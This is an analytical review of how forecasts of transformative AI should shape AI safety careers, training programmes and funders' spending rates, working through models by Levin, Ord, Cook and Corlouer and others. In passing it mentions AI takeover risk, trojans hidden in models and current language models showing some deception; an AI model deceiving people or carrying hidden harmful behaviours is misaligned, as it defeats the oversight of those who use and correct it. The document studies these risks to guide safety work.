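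Taylor and MacAskill don't put much trust in the order. They first expected later dates to lead to better futures, because a very early arrival seems so chaotic. Working through the estimates made them doubt this, mainly because they had underrated how much a late date raises China's chance of a decisive lead. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise "on a different day", could easily have put 2027 first. They think the main lesson is that people should consider both how much they can lower the risk of a takeover and how good the future would be without one.

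### Advice for researchers, funders and people improving the future

Taylor and MacAskill don't estimate how much takeover risk anyone could remove at each date, so this part of their advice relies on judgement. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would pass the threshold, and advise them to focus on early dates. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. It's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, when the field is short of people rather than money, and a slower transition would give funders more time to pay for AI workers. They suggest that people who work on the quality of the future focus on 2045 or so, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives late.

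A funder's money may also grow while she waits. Taylor and MacAskill report growth of 10 to 25% a year in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' time and money. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. But other people's spending on safety will grow too. If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, a funder's influence stays the same when her money and the field's total both triple. She gains influence by waiting only if her money grows faster than the total.

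The advice to people working on the quality of the future has the weakest support, since the paper reaches no conclusion on whether they could improve the future more at a late date or an early one. A later date brings better understanding and probably more resources. But many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and they would lose much of their influence if a government took over development or the lead moved to China. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 60% with a 2027 date and 85% with a 2045 date. Work on the quality of the future would then have about 40% more leverage in the late case, but the advantage would disappear if the people doing it lost 30% of their influence.

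Anyone who uses these estimates still has to multiply them by the probability of each timeline, and those probabilities can easily matter more than a difference of 29 or 54%. Someone who shares Lifland and colleagues' November forecast might think the 2027 case three times as likely as the 2035 case, and should then plan for 2027 even if they could reduce risk only a little over half as much in that case. But the end of 2027 is now little more than a year away, so a project that needs eighteen months no longer fits, although it did when the note came out.

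### Levin's calculation about a master's degree

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin compares a policy job with a two-year master's degree. The comparison is easier to check because he gives a number for every step. He assumes the degree's 40% boost disappears after 2036, when the rest of the person's career will matter more.

He starts with decision importance, the share of the important decisions about AI that fall in each period, and takes the shares from a conversation with Greenblatt. He then multiplies each share by his leverage multiplier, which is 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036 and 1/3 after that. The results for the four periods are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which add up to 103.3, so the years before 2029 get about 44% of the total. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with milder multipliers of 1.5 and 2/3 in place of 3 and 1/3.

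| Period | Decision importance | Weighted with 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 | Weighted with 1.5, 1, 1 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

With Levin's multipliers, the years before 2029 have by far the largest share, while with the milder ones the years after 2036 are slightly ahead. Someone who takes the job gains whatever she can do before 2029, which is 15 points times the early multiplier. Someone who takes the degree gains an extra 40% of the 45 points that fall between 2029 and 2036, which is 18. The degree is better only if the early multiplier is below 1.2. With a multiplier of 3, the job is worth 45 points and the degree 18, and choosing the degree would lose about 26% of the total. With a multiplier of 1.5, the job is still better, at 22.5 points, but choosing the degree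 would lose only about 5%. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because both paths are equally useful by then.

The source of the multipliers is weak. Levin got his figures by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work. He thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as the arguments for smaller ones. He doesn't report how widely the answers varied, so a reader can't tell whether 1.2 would have been an unusual reply.

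Some of his other assumptions matter nearly as much. If the degree kept its 40% benefit after 2036, it would score higher than the job under the milder multipliers, 28.7 to 22.5. The 15% for the years before 2029 also seems to include decisions made in 2026, before the person starts either the job or the degree. If a third of that 15% falls in 2026, the degree scores higher at any early multiplier below 1.8.

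Shorter forecasts favour the job. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they might change if he thought about them again. If the importance of the years before 2029 also doubled, from 15% to 30%, and that of the other periods shrank in proportion, the job would be the better choice even without any extra leverage for early dates.

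Levin's multipliers account for neglectedness and for the ease of planning for a familiar world. They don't seem to account for Taylor and MacAskill's point that the future may be worth more if AI arrives around 2035. If we divide his early multiplier of 3 by their ratios of 1.29 and 1.54, we get about 2.3 and 1.9, and the job still comes out ahead. But if we start from the milder multiplier of 1.5, we get about 1.16 and 0.97, and the degree comes out ahead in both cases. Neither the milder multiplier nor the division by their ratios is enough to change the result alone, but together they do.

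Levin doesn't judge all slow projects alike. He considers a master's degree a fairly flexible investment, since it will be useful in many situations if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. He thinks research designed for a late arrival is a riskier bet, because the researcher has to guess what AI and the world will look like by then.

### Ord's broad timelines and Greenblatt's reply

Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues for spreading one's expectations over a wide range of dates. Well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that many equally capable people are wrong. Individual forecasters are also very uncertain. From Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, which he has since moved earlier, Ord calculated a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Someone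 who planned only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability.

A five-year book project keeps 80% of its value on Ord's forecast, so its author should drop it only for something quicker that is at least 80% as good. Ord accepts that short timelines deserve extra weight, and he wants governments to prepare for them much more than they do. He worries about betting on short timelines only when the people doing so already work on AI risk.

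Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. One reason was his shorter forecast, which gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated within five years. He also thought that effort achieves more if AI arrives early, partly because early arrival is more dangerous and partly because people think more practically about the near future. He expected work aimed at an early date to remain useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at a late date seems to transfer less well.

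A rough calculation can separate these reasons by comparing a project that pays off in five years, but is worthless if AI arrives first, with work that is useful immediately. The table shows how many times better than the immediate work the slow project must be if AI arrives late for it to be the right choice overall. The calculation treats Ord's and Greenblatt's milestones as the same deadline and uses Levin's multiplier of 3 because neither Ord nor Greenblatt gave a figure for leverage.

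| Assumption | 20% chance of AI within five years (Ord) | 50% chance (Greenblatt) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra leverage if AI arrives early | 1.25 | 2 |
| Three times the leverage if AI arrives early | 1.75 | 4 |
| Same, but immediate work keeps only 30% of its value if AI arrives late | 1.05 | 3.3 |

If we start from Ord's forecast without extra leverage, switching to Greenblatt's forecast makes slightly more difference than adding the leverage. With both changes, the slow project has to be 4 times as good as immediate work, up from 1.25 times. How well immediate work holds up matters a lot on Ord's forecast, where the slow project may have to be only slightly better. On Greenblatt's forecast, the slow project has to be more than three times as good whether or not immediate work holds up well.

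In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord agreed that work for short timelines has special advantages and said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value. He thought the project would still be the better choice if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. A tenfold advantage is enough in every case in the table, so much of the disagreement is about how often people have such an option.

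One of Ord's examples is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. But someone deciding whether to start an organisation has to include failed attempts in the average, so a one-in-fifty chance of a hundredfold success is worth only as much as a certain doubling.

Ord and Greenblatt also respond differently to disagreement among experts. Ord treats it as a main reason for a broad distribution. Greenblatt said that deferring to other experts would widen his distribution a little and move his median later, but wouldn't change his conclusion much. He was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of the work should go into improving the future, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He rejected both claims at the time, though he was very uncertain.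 Taylor and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the second is true.

Another reader accepted Ord's broad timelines but doubted that the community was preparing well for AI to arrive early. The reader wrote that researchers who study problems other than alignment almost never ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. The reader's best answer was to pause AI development, which would mean focusing mostly on policy work rather than research.

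### Acting on rough estimates

Calculations like these are most useful for showing what a person must believe to prefer one plan. Someone who takes the degree Levin considers for its impact should be able to explain why her early multiplier is below 1.2, or which of his other numbers is wrong. She can't get the multiplier from the calculations, because nobody has measured how much any past project lowered the risk of a takeover. Agreement among the estimates wouldn't establish its value either, since they share sources. For example, Levin took his importance shares from Greenblatt, and Delaney commented on a draft of the Forethought note before publishing his own advice.

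The choice of dates can also distort the answer. One commenter on Kidd's post, who expected AGI within five years, complained that the years 2027, 2032 and 2042 would push people towards plans that were no help at all. Forethought's early and middle cases, 2027 and 2035, are eight years apart, and Greenblatt's median of March 2031 falls between them. By then today's leading companies may still be ahead, as in the 2027 case, but governments will have had several years to react, as in the 2035 case, so a reader with that median can't simply adopt the numbers for either date.

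Another commenter pointed out that Kidd's procedure leaves out the value of learning. Someone who plans as if certain of a date sees no benefit in testing that date or her own ability at research. A short research project might therefore be a better first step than its direct results suggest, because it would improve her estimates before she commits several years to a doctorate.

Ord responds to the uncertainty by recommending that people specialise, so that the community as a whole covers every plausible date without each person having to. Those who can achieve something now should keep doing so, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. People also need to track what others are doing, since leverage depends partly on neglectedness. If enough people act on an early multiplier of 3, the early case becomes less neglected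 and the multiplier falls, possibly to the point where the next person should take the degree.

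## Cost-effectiveness models of training and field-building

A student programme is worth a long wait only if it produces researchers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, commissioned models that estimate how much research several programmes generate per dollar. Four are for students and three are for machine learning professionals.

The unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in the machine-learning community, at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs. A professor's work counts ten times as much as a scientist's, and the work of an engineer or PhD student counts a tenth as much. Research on trojans, which are harmful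 behaviours that someone has hidden in a model, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Later work counts for less, partly because the researcher may have left AI by then.

The models multiply these weights together for each participant and add up the results over 60 years, both with and without the programme. The difference is the programme's benefit. In the simplest example from the Center for AI Safety, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists whose research would otherwise be irrelevant to safety, and makes it 1% as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. Each scientist contributes 0.6 QARYs over 60 years, for a total of 60, or 600 per million dollars.

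In this example, a year of research 60 years from now counts as much as a year today. The full models discount research by 20% a year, which makes 60 years of work worth about five years' work today and lowers the result from 600 to about 50. The first ten of the 60 years account for about 4.5 of those five, so a 20% discount rate has much the same effect as a planning horizon of about ten years.

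| Programme | Cost | QARYs per $1 million before adjusting for time | After adjusting for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference social | $5,200 | 394,000 | 29,000 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 5,500 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
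| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 340 | 4.7 |

The adjustment for time covers discounting, changes in productivity over a career and the chance of leaving AI, but discounting accounts for most of the effect. It divides the value of the professional programmes by about 14, the student group by 20, the stipends and the course by about 50, and the Atlas Fellowship, which has the youngest participants, by about 70.

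The adjustment changes the ranking only by moving the prize above the stipends. It moves Atlas by a factor of about five relative to the professional programmes, while the best programme in the last column scores about 6,000 times as high as the worst. Differences in cost per participant matter much more than the adjustment. The social, for example, cost about $15 per participant, though a funder with a large budget would soon run out of socials to fund. The models also leave out Atlas's aims other than safety research.

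### What a different discount rate changes

The Center chose 20% because new research fields often grow exponentially at first, so people who arrive early have an unusually large influence. It guesses that mechanistic interpretability would have had about 20% more researchers by 2023 if the field had started a year earlier. The Center also considers a rate of 30% plausible.

This reasoning suits the founder of a new field better than someone who joins an established one, as most people who go through a training programme will. It also assumes that 20% more researchers make a field 20% more valuable, although later researchers may add less than earlier ones.

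Others argue that the most useful safety research needs better models and concepts than exist today. On that view, the discount rate could even be negative. The Center replies that future systems will probably resemble today's language models, which already show some forms of deception, and that tests and benchmarks should stay useful even if the technology changes. Since 2023, AI has also become a research tool, which is another reason to expect a year of work to produce more if it is done later.

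The discount rate matters a great deal for students. Someone about to start the third year of an undergraduate degree would finish a PhD in roughly eight years. At a 20% annual discount rate, one year of research today is worth about 6 years of research done then, and at 30% it is worth about 17. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today is worth only 0.23 of a year done then.

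As the discount rate rises, student programmes become less cost-effective relative to professional ones. Among the four student programmes, Atlas does relatively worse at high rates, while the student group does relatively better because some of its members are already doing PhDs. The student group ranks first of the four at very high rates and joint last at very low ones. The stipends are the most cost-effective of all seven programmes at very low rates. They are less cost-effective than the workshop and the social even before any adjustment for time, so they probably rank first only if later research is worth more than today's. The three professional programmes always rank in the same order, because all three aim to influence research that starts immediately.

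The Center mentions shorter AI timelines only as a further reason for a higher rate, so its 20% rate seems to leave out most of the chance that AI arrives before a student is ready. If AI has a 13% chance of arriving each year, which gives even odds within five years, research done next year is worth 0.8 × 0.87, or about 70%, of the same research done today. The combined rate is therefore about 30%. The table shows how many years of research done eight years from now are worth as much as one year done today, if research after transformative AI arrives has no value. The last column uses the minimum yearly chance that Kokotajlo's November forecast implies.

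| Value of research, leaving aside AI's arrival | No chance of arrival | 13% chance a year | 28% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 20% a year | 0.23 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Falls 20% a year | 6 | 18 | about 80 |
| Falls 30% a year | 17 | 53 | about 240 |

The top row shows that even someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable every year should prefer research today if the yearly chance of arrival is above about 17%, the rate that gives even odds of arrival within slightly less than four years. She can fund the workshop and still believe that later researchers will have much better models to study.

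### Guesses about participants

How much a programme changes people's research is harder to estimate than the discount rate. For the trojan-detection prize, the modellers assumed that half of the participating scientists, professors and PhD students already worked on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They then assumed that the prize moved 2% of the participants' later research to trojans, which raised the average to 5.15. If the true shift were 0.2%, the long-term benefit would be a tenth as large.

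The modellers got these figures by asking practitioners what they thought participants worked on, then adjusting the answers to be consistent. The Center acknowledges that this is "not a robust method" for such an important number, and recommends comparing participants' publications before and after the programme with those of a control group. It estimates that switching between two plausible views of which research is relevant could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold. On the Center's figures, raising the discount rate from 20% to 30% cuts the value of a year of research done eight years from now by a factor of three.

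The score for the social shows how much can depend on such guesses. One reader found in the code that the average attendee added about half a QARY, which seemed surprisingly high for a social event. The modellers had counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee.

Readers also questioned the baselines, estimates of what the same money would achieve if a funder paid researchers directly. In the model, paying a scientist $500,000 to study trojans for one year yields 84 QARYs, or about 170 per million dollars. The figure is high because the modellers assumed that the scientist is ten times as able as average and that the topic is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 QARYs before discounting. On these assumptions, hiring the scientist is slightly more cost-effective than running the student group, which yields 140 QARYs per million dollars. If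 the scientist were only five times as able as average, the student group would be more cost-effective.

All these inputs reflect the Center's own views on which research matters and how soon, and it expects other organisations to choose different values. Policy work has no value in the models because a QARY measures only research. If a member of a student group becomes a civil servant and drafts a good AI law, the group gets no credit. A funder therefore can't use the models to decide whether a shorter horizon should move her money from training to policy. The Center suggests that people could compare the two by setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other kinds of benefit.

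### What training programmes report

Later evaluations have looked at what participants actually did, rather than predicting it as the 2023 models do. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks. According to Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, 5 to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. A preliminary result put the cost per new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000.

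In an online discussion of these figures, one person assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and do ten years of useful work, which gave 333 QARYs per million dollars. Another pointed out that at a 20% discount rate even an endless career is worth only five QARYs, so ten years of work can't be worth ten. Discounting, and assuming that only half of the recruits become scientists, lowered the estimate to about 75. If the recruits needed three years to get started, that would halve. The camp would be level with the undergraduate stipends on the first estimate and far below the student group on the last.

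Other programmes mostly report how many of their graduates find work in the field. MATS, a twelve-week research fellowship, has trained 446 fellows over four years, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, reports that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. It also counts more than 10,000 alumni and says that only a few thousand people worldwide are working to make AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, so either BlueDot's alumni make up most of the field, many of those roles are outside it, or the 25% applies only to some graduates.

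Neither organisation's figure shows how many people would have found such work anyway. MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done instead, and let them give several answers. Alignment research without a mentor was mentioned by 24%, alignment research with a mentor by 13%, and a non-alignment job at a technology company by 21%. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, but the 123 who replied were disproportionately engaged or successful, according to *Where do MATS alumni go*.

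The evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only one had published its full cost per outcome. The training organisation ML4Good responded by publishing an impact assessment that includes its costs, and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort. There is little evidence for the amount of money being spent. Coefficient Giving's field-building team alone gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

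Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed out, by checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. A commenter suggested that MATS fill one cohort by lottery from among its best applicants. Kidd, who works at MATS, objected that AGI is probably only a few years away and that a weaker cohort would waste scarce mentors' time. He added that the fellowship's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

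Kidd's objection partly holds for a lottery, because if the horizon is two years, a trial that takes 18 months leaves only six months to use the result. But Thomas-Walters points out that her design looks back at people who applied in earlier years, so nobody has to wait or turn away a strong applicant. Short timelines make evidence that a funder can get within weeks more valuable, and the programmes already hold the application scores.

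Thomas-Walters's design compares borderline applicants, so it would miss a course's effect on its strongest participants. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good said that its courses exist mainly for the best three of about fifteen participants. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest people are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. Even a perfect comparison would not show whether a participant's employer could have hired someone equally good instead. If so, the programme has helped one person get a job without adding much to the field.

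MATS describes its main aim as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if many would have got there eventually. In an earlier alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Gains of this size matter more on a short horizon. Suppose the fellowship lets a researcher start work in 12 months instead of 18. If transformative AI arrives in three years, her working time before then rises by a third, from 18 months to 24. If it arrives in twenty years, the increase is less than 3%.

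### Students who start sooner

Kairos (2026), which supports university AI safety groups and runs a research training programme, now estimates that its most promising participants take five to nine months to have an impact. When it started in 2024, its staff expected this to take one to three years. They worried that this was too slow if AI arrived soon, and considered moving their efforts elsewhere. Kairos is now expanding its support for student groups, even though timelines have shortened.

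At a 20% discount rate, someone's first useful year of research is worth about 5 times as much if it begins in seven months as it is if it begins in eight years, the time a future PhD student needs. At a 30% rate, it is worth about 14 times as much. A high discount rate is therefore a strong argument against programmes that lead to doctorates, but a much weaker one against programmes that lead to jobs within the year.

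Kairos thinks the lag fell mainly because people feel more urgency about AI. Some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to work on safety. Expecting AI soon can therefore shorten the payoff lag, because it makes people more willing to skip steps in their training. But those who skip the doctorate may do less valuable research. In the Center's models, an engineer counts as a tenth of a scientist, and a new PhD graduate as about two thirds on average.

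The new estimate also covers only about the top 10% of participants in one programme and the top 30% in another. Kairos published it in an announcement of new funding and job openings, and gave no supporting data. Its staff identified about 80 former participants who now have full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations, and checked each case by hand. They believe Kairos was the main reason for a large fraction of these moves, but they haven't published a comparison group either.

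### A calculator that ends careers at AGI

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) presents a calculator that a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania built to help decide between a career in AI safety and starting a business to donate the profits. The calculator assumes that a career's useful years end when AGI arrives. By default, the student graduates in May 2029 and AGI arrives around the start of 2033, which leaves about 3.6 working years.

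The calculator also adjusts for inexperience, assuming that a new researcher produces 30% as much as the average researcher in the first two years, 70% in the next two and 80% after that. The 3.6 years are worth 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 quality-adjusted years, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field.

| Model | Working years counted | Value after adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| QARY models, research starting now | Up to 60 | About 5 |
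| QARY models, research starting after a PhD in eight years | About 52 | About 0.8 |
| Discussion of AI Safety Camp | 10 | About 4.5, or 2.3 after a three-year delay |
| Career calculator | 3.6 | 1.7 |

The first three rows use only the 20% discount rate, and the last uses only the calculator's allowance for inexperience. The MATS, BlueDot and Kairos figures count people in jobs and don't assume a career length.

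The adjusted values of a 60-year career and a 3.6-year one are fairly close, and a future PhD student's adjusted value is lower than that of the graduate who has to stop in 2033. The two methods respond differently to a new forecast. If AGI arrived at the start of 2038 instead, the graduate would have 8.6 working years in the calculator, worth about 5.7 quality-adjusted years. Her output would more than triple because most of the added years come after she has gained experience. In the QARY models, someone would have to decide how much the later date should lower the discount rate, and the Center gives no rule for that.

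The calculator's main result was that a career in safety does as much good as donating about $5 million a year to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. That figure is unreliable. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the student had given the group's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe as 0.75%, when its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student also dated the AGI forecast to January 2026, but it came from January 2023. The student added a correction and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

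The benefit is proportional to the risk, so correcting the first error would raise the benefit about 33-fold, compared with roughly threefold for moving the AGI date from 2033 to 2038. The calculator also assumes that safety research always helps. One commenter thought that much past research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise. If so, more working years would make the result worse.

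On the shortest forecasts, the choice of multipliers hardly matters. If AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, as Kokotajlo thinks likely, and useful careers end then, a student who graduates in May 2029 has no working years. She could contribute only by starting before she graduates, as some participants in Kairos's programmes have done.

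## Models of how fast to spend a safety budget

A funder can save her money for later, which a student can't do with working years. Money she doesn't give away this year stays invested, and in a few years she may have twice as much to give. But if transformative AI arrives first, the saved money may do nothing for safety. So besides choosing projects, she has to choose a spending rate, the share of her capital that she gives away each year.

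Suppose a dollar buys the same amount of safety in any year, and money left over when AI arrives is worthless. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the money grows fast enough to offset the risk that AI arrives before it is spent. With a 13% yearly chance of arrival, the money has to grow by about 15% a year, since 1.15 × 0.87 is about 1. On Ord's forecast, growth of about 6% a year is enough until 2038, while on Kokotajlo's it has to be at least 39%.

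This rule tells a funder to spend either everything or nothing. Real funders run short of good projects if they spend too much at once, and they don't know how much safety work is enough. Formal models add these complications and search for the best spending schedule.

### Dickens's collective donor

Michael Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, asks whether short timelines call for faster spending. He treats everyone who funds AI safety as a single donor who decides once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. Humanity survives if the donor has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, and dies out otherwise. Dickens gives both the arrival date and the amount of research needed a log-normal distribution, so someone whose median estimate for AGI is 30 years away might still think 300 years plausible.

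The donor also values money left over after AGI, in proportion to the logarithm of the remaining capital. Since the logarithm falls without limit as the capital approaches zero, spending everything is never the best choice. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value. The best spending rates in that draft were much higher, and in some cases the donor spent the whole budget in one decade.

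A computer search over the next two centuries gave these schedules:

| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| Ten years away | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | Up to 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In this model, which Dickens calls a toy model, a shorter timeline leads to faster spending, though the rate never exceeds 5% a year. The two-century limit matters little to a donor with a short timeline, but the ten-year steps matter a lot, because medians of two and eight years both fall within the ten years covered by the donor's first decision.

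A reader asked what would happen if the scarce resource were people rather than money. Dickens adapted the model by treating recruitment as an investment that returns 20% a year. He assumed a median AGI date of 2050 and a community with 1% of the labour it would probably need. The best schedule was to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. This is an extreme version of Ord's 2014 advice, and under the assumed median it leaves a 50% chance that AGI arrives before any of the research begins. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly.

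### Research, influence and a possible warning

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) also assumes a single funder, but lets the funder change spending continuously and divide it between research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence means some control over how companies develop AI, through personal connections or policy.

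Three equations describe how the funder's money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change each year. With Cook's central guesses filled in, they are

change in M = rM − x − y

change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R

change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

where x and y are yearly spending on research and influence in millions of dollars. The growth rate of capital, r, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%.

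The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces only about 1.23 times as much new research (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). A funder who spends $100 million in each of two years therefore gets about 60% more research than one who spends $200 million in a single year. A short timeline limits this gain because it leaves fewer years to spread the money over.

Diminishing returns also weaken the case for saving. At 20% growth, capital doubles in about four years, but spending the doubled sum in one year buys only 1.23 times as much research as spending the original sum. With a 13% yearly chance of arrival, the funder has only a 57% chance of reaching that year before arrival, so on average waiting buys about 70% as much research as spending now.

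Research and influence also lose value over time, research by about 3% a year as AI changes and influence by about 25% a year because the companies the funder influences may fall behind. If AGI arrives two years after she pays for them, 94% of the research and 61% of the influence is still useful. After eight years, the figures are 79% and 14%.

The factor c represents competition. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that this figure would eventually fall to 2% as other groups tried to sway AI companies. Influence also makes it easier to gain more influence, which is why I appears in the first term of its own equation.

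Cook and Corlouer then combine research and influence into a single measure of preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at very negative values whichever is scarcer holds everything back. Cook chose 0.3, on the view that safety is mainly a technical problem that nobody can solve in practice without influencing AI developers. The chance of success if AGI arrives now, Q, follows an S-shaped curve:

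Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

The chance is 50% when preparedness equals S₀, and l sets how steep the curve is. The funder tries to maximise

U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year for other disasters that could make the work pointless. U is therefore the overall chance of success, slightly reduced for later dates.

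The model can also include a "fire alarm", a warning from which the funder learns exactly how much time remains, so that she can spend some of her savings before it runs out. The main results leave it out. A six-month warning in which she could spend 10% of her money raised U by 36%, and a one-year warning in which she could spend 20% raised it by 56%. The warning also made it best to spend faster beforehand, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. In a later version Cook expected the opposite effect, so the model gives little guidance on whether to hold money back for a warning.

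A user has to set about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each of his guesses, but sometimes only five. The program can also fail to find the best spending schedule.

### What the 2022 model found

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that the community was then spending at most 3%. The table gives the best average rate for 2022 to 2030 and, in brackets, how much better the best schedule did than spending 4% a year forever. Their figures for the two cases with ranges are inconsistent.

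| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% a year (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

The timeline matters most when safety is hard. A small budget then does little good because it falls on the flat left-hand part of the S-curve. If the funder probably has decades, she does better to save until she can afford to reach the steep part, but if the median timeline is eight years, she doesn't have time to save that much.

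Research and influence each got about half of this decade's spending in every case, so the timeline had much more effect on how fast the funder should spend than on what she should buy. In later decades, spending on influence falls more steeply than spending on research, probably because competition makes influence expensive. The even split depends on Cook's guesses. If research and influence were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money would go to research. If they were very poor substitutes, the funder would have to spend quickly on influence, which she has less of.

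The best schedule was usually 5 to 15% better than spending only the investment returns, which keeps the capital constant. These are relative gains in U, so a 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%. In the same model, starting with 50% more money would raise U by 22%. The gains are less precise than they look. In the hard case with a 2030 median, the best schedule beat spending the returns by 15% but beat spending a constant 4% by only 12%. This implies that spending 4% is better than spending the returns, even though the returns start at 20%, which is closer to the best rate of 35%. Part of the reason may be that Cook and Corlouer scored the constant 4% strategy over unlimited time but the best schedule only up to 2100.

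They also tested the pessimist's argument for preparing for a late arrival and found that saving for that case paid off only occasionally. In their example of when it did, the median arrival date was 2030, the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately was 0.1%, the discount rate was 0.5%, and research could easily replace influence. Conversely, a funder with a 2050 median should still spend fast if influence is essential and rapidly getting more expensive.

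In November 2022 Cook replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and drew values from them at random. With this change, the best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the funder could change her rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. Cook used few random draws, so these figures are preliminary. Still, they suggest that the 35% rate suits a funder who is confident that safety is hard and AGI is near, and that a funder who is unsure of both should spend far less.

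### Inputs that have changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer assumed that the community had $4 billion for AI safety, based on an estimate of $32.3 billion for all effective altruist causes. Of that total, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed a few weeks after they published. The total may now be much larger than they assumed, since Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In the model, a funder with ten times as much money should spend a much larger share of it each year, because she can afford to aim for the steep part of the S-curve right away.

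Timelines have shortened even more. In October 2022 the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, and the shortest case in the table put the median eight years away. Lifland and colleagues now expect their milestone within about a year. The model's log-normal distributions also give very little probability to the first few years. None of the nine cases therefore fits a funder who shares the shortest current forecasts, and she would probably spend too slowly if she followed the 2030 column.

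### The value of knowing the timeline

A funder could also spend money or time improving her forecast. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much that would be worth, using a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. He worked out the best schedule for a funder who believed one timeline, scored it as if the other were true, and compared that score with the score of the schedule she would have chosen had she known the true timeline.

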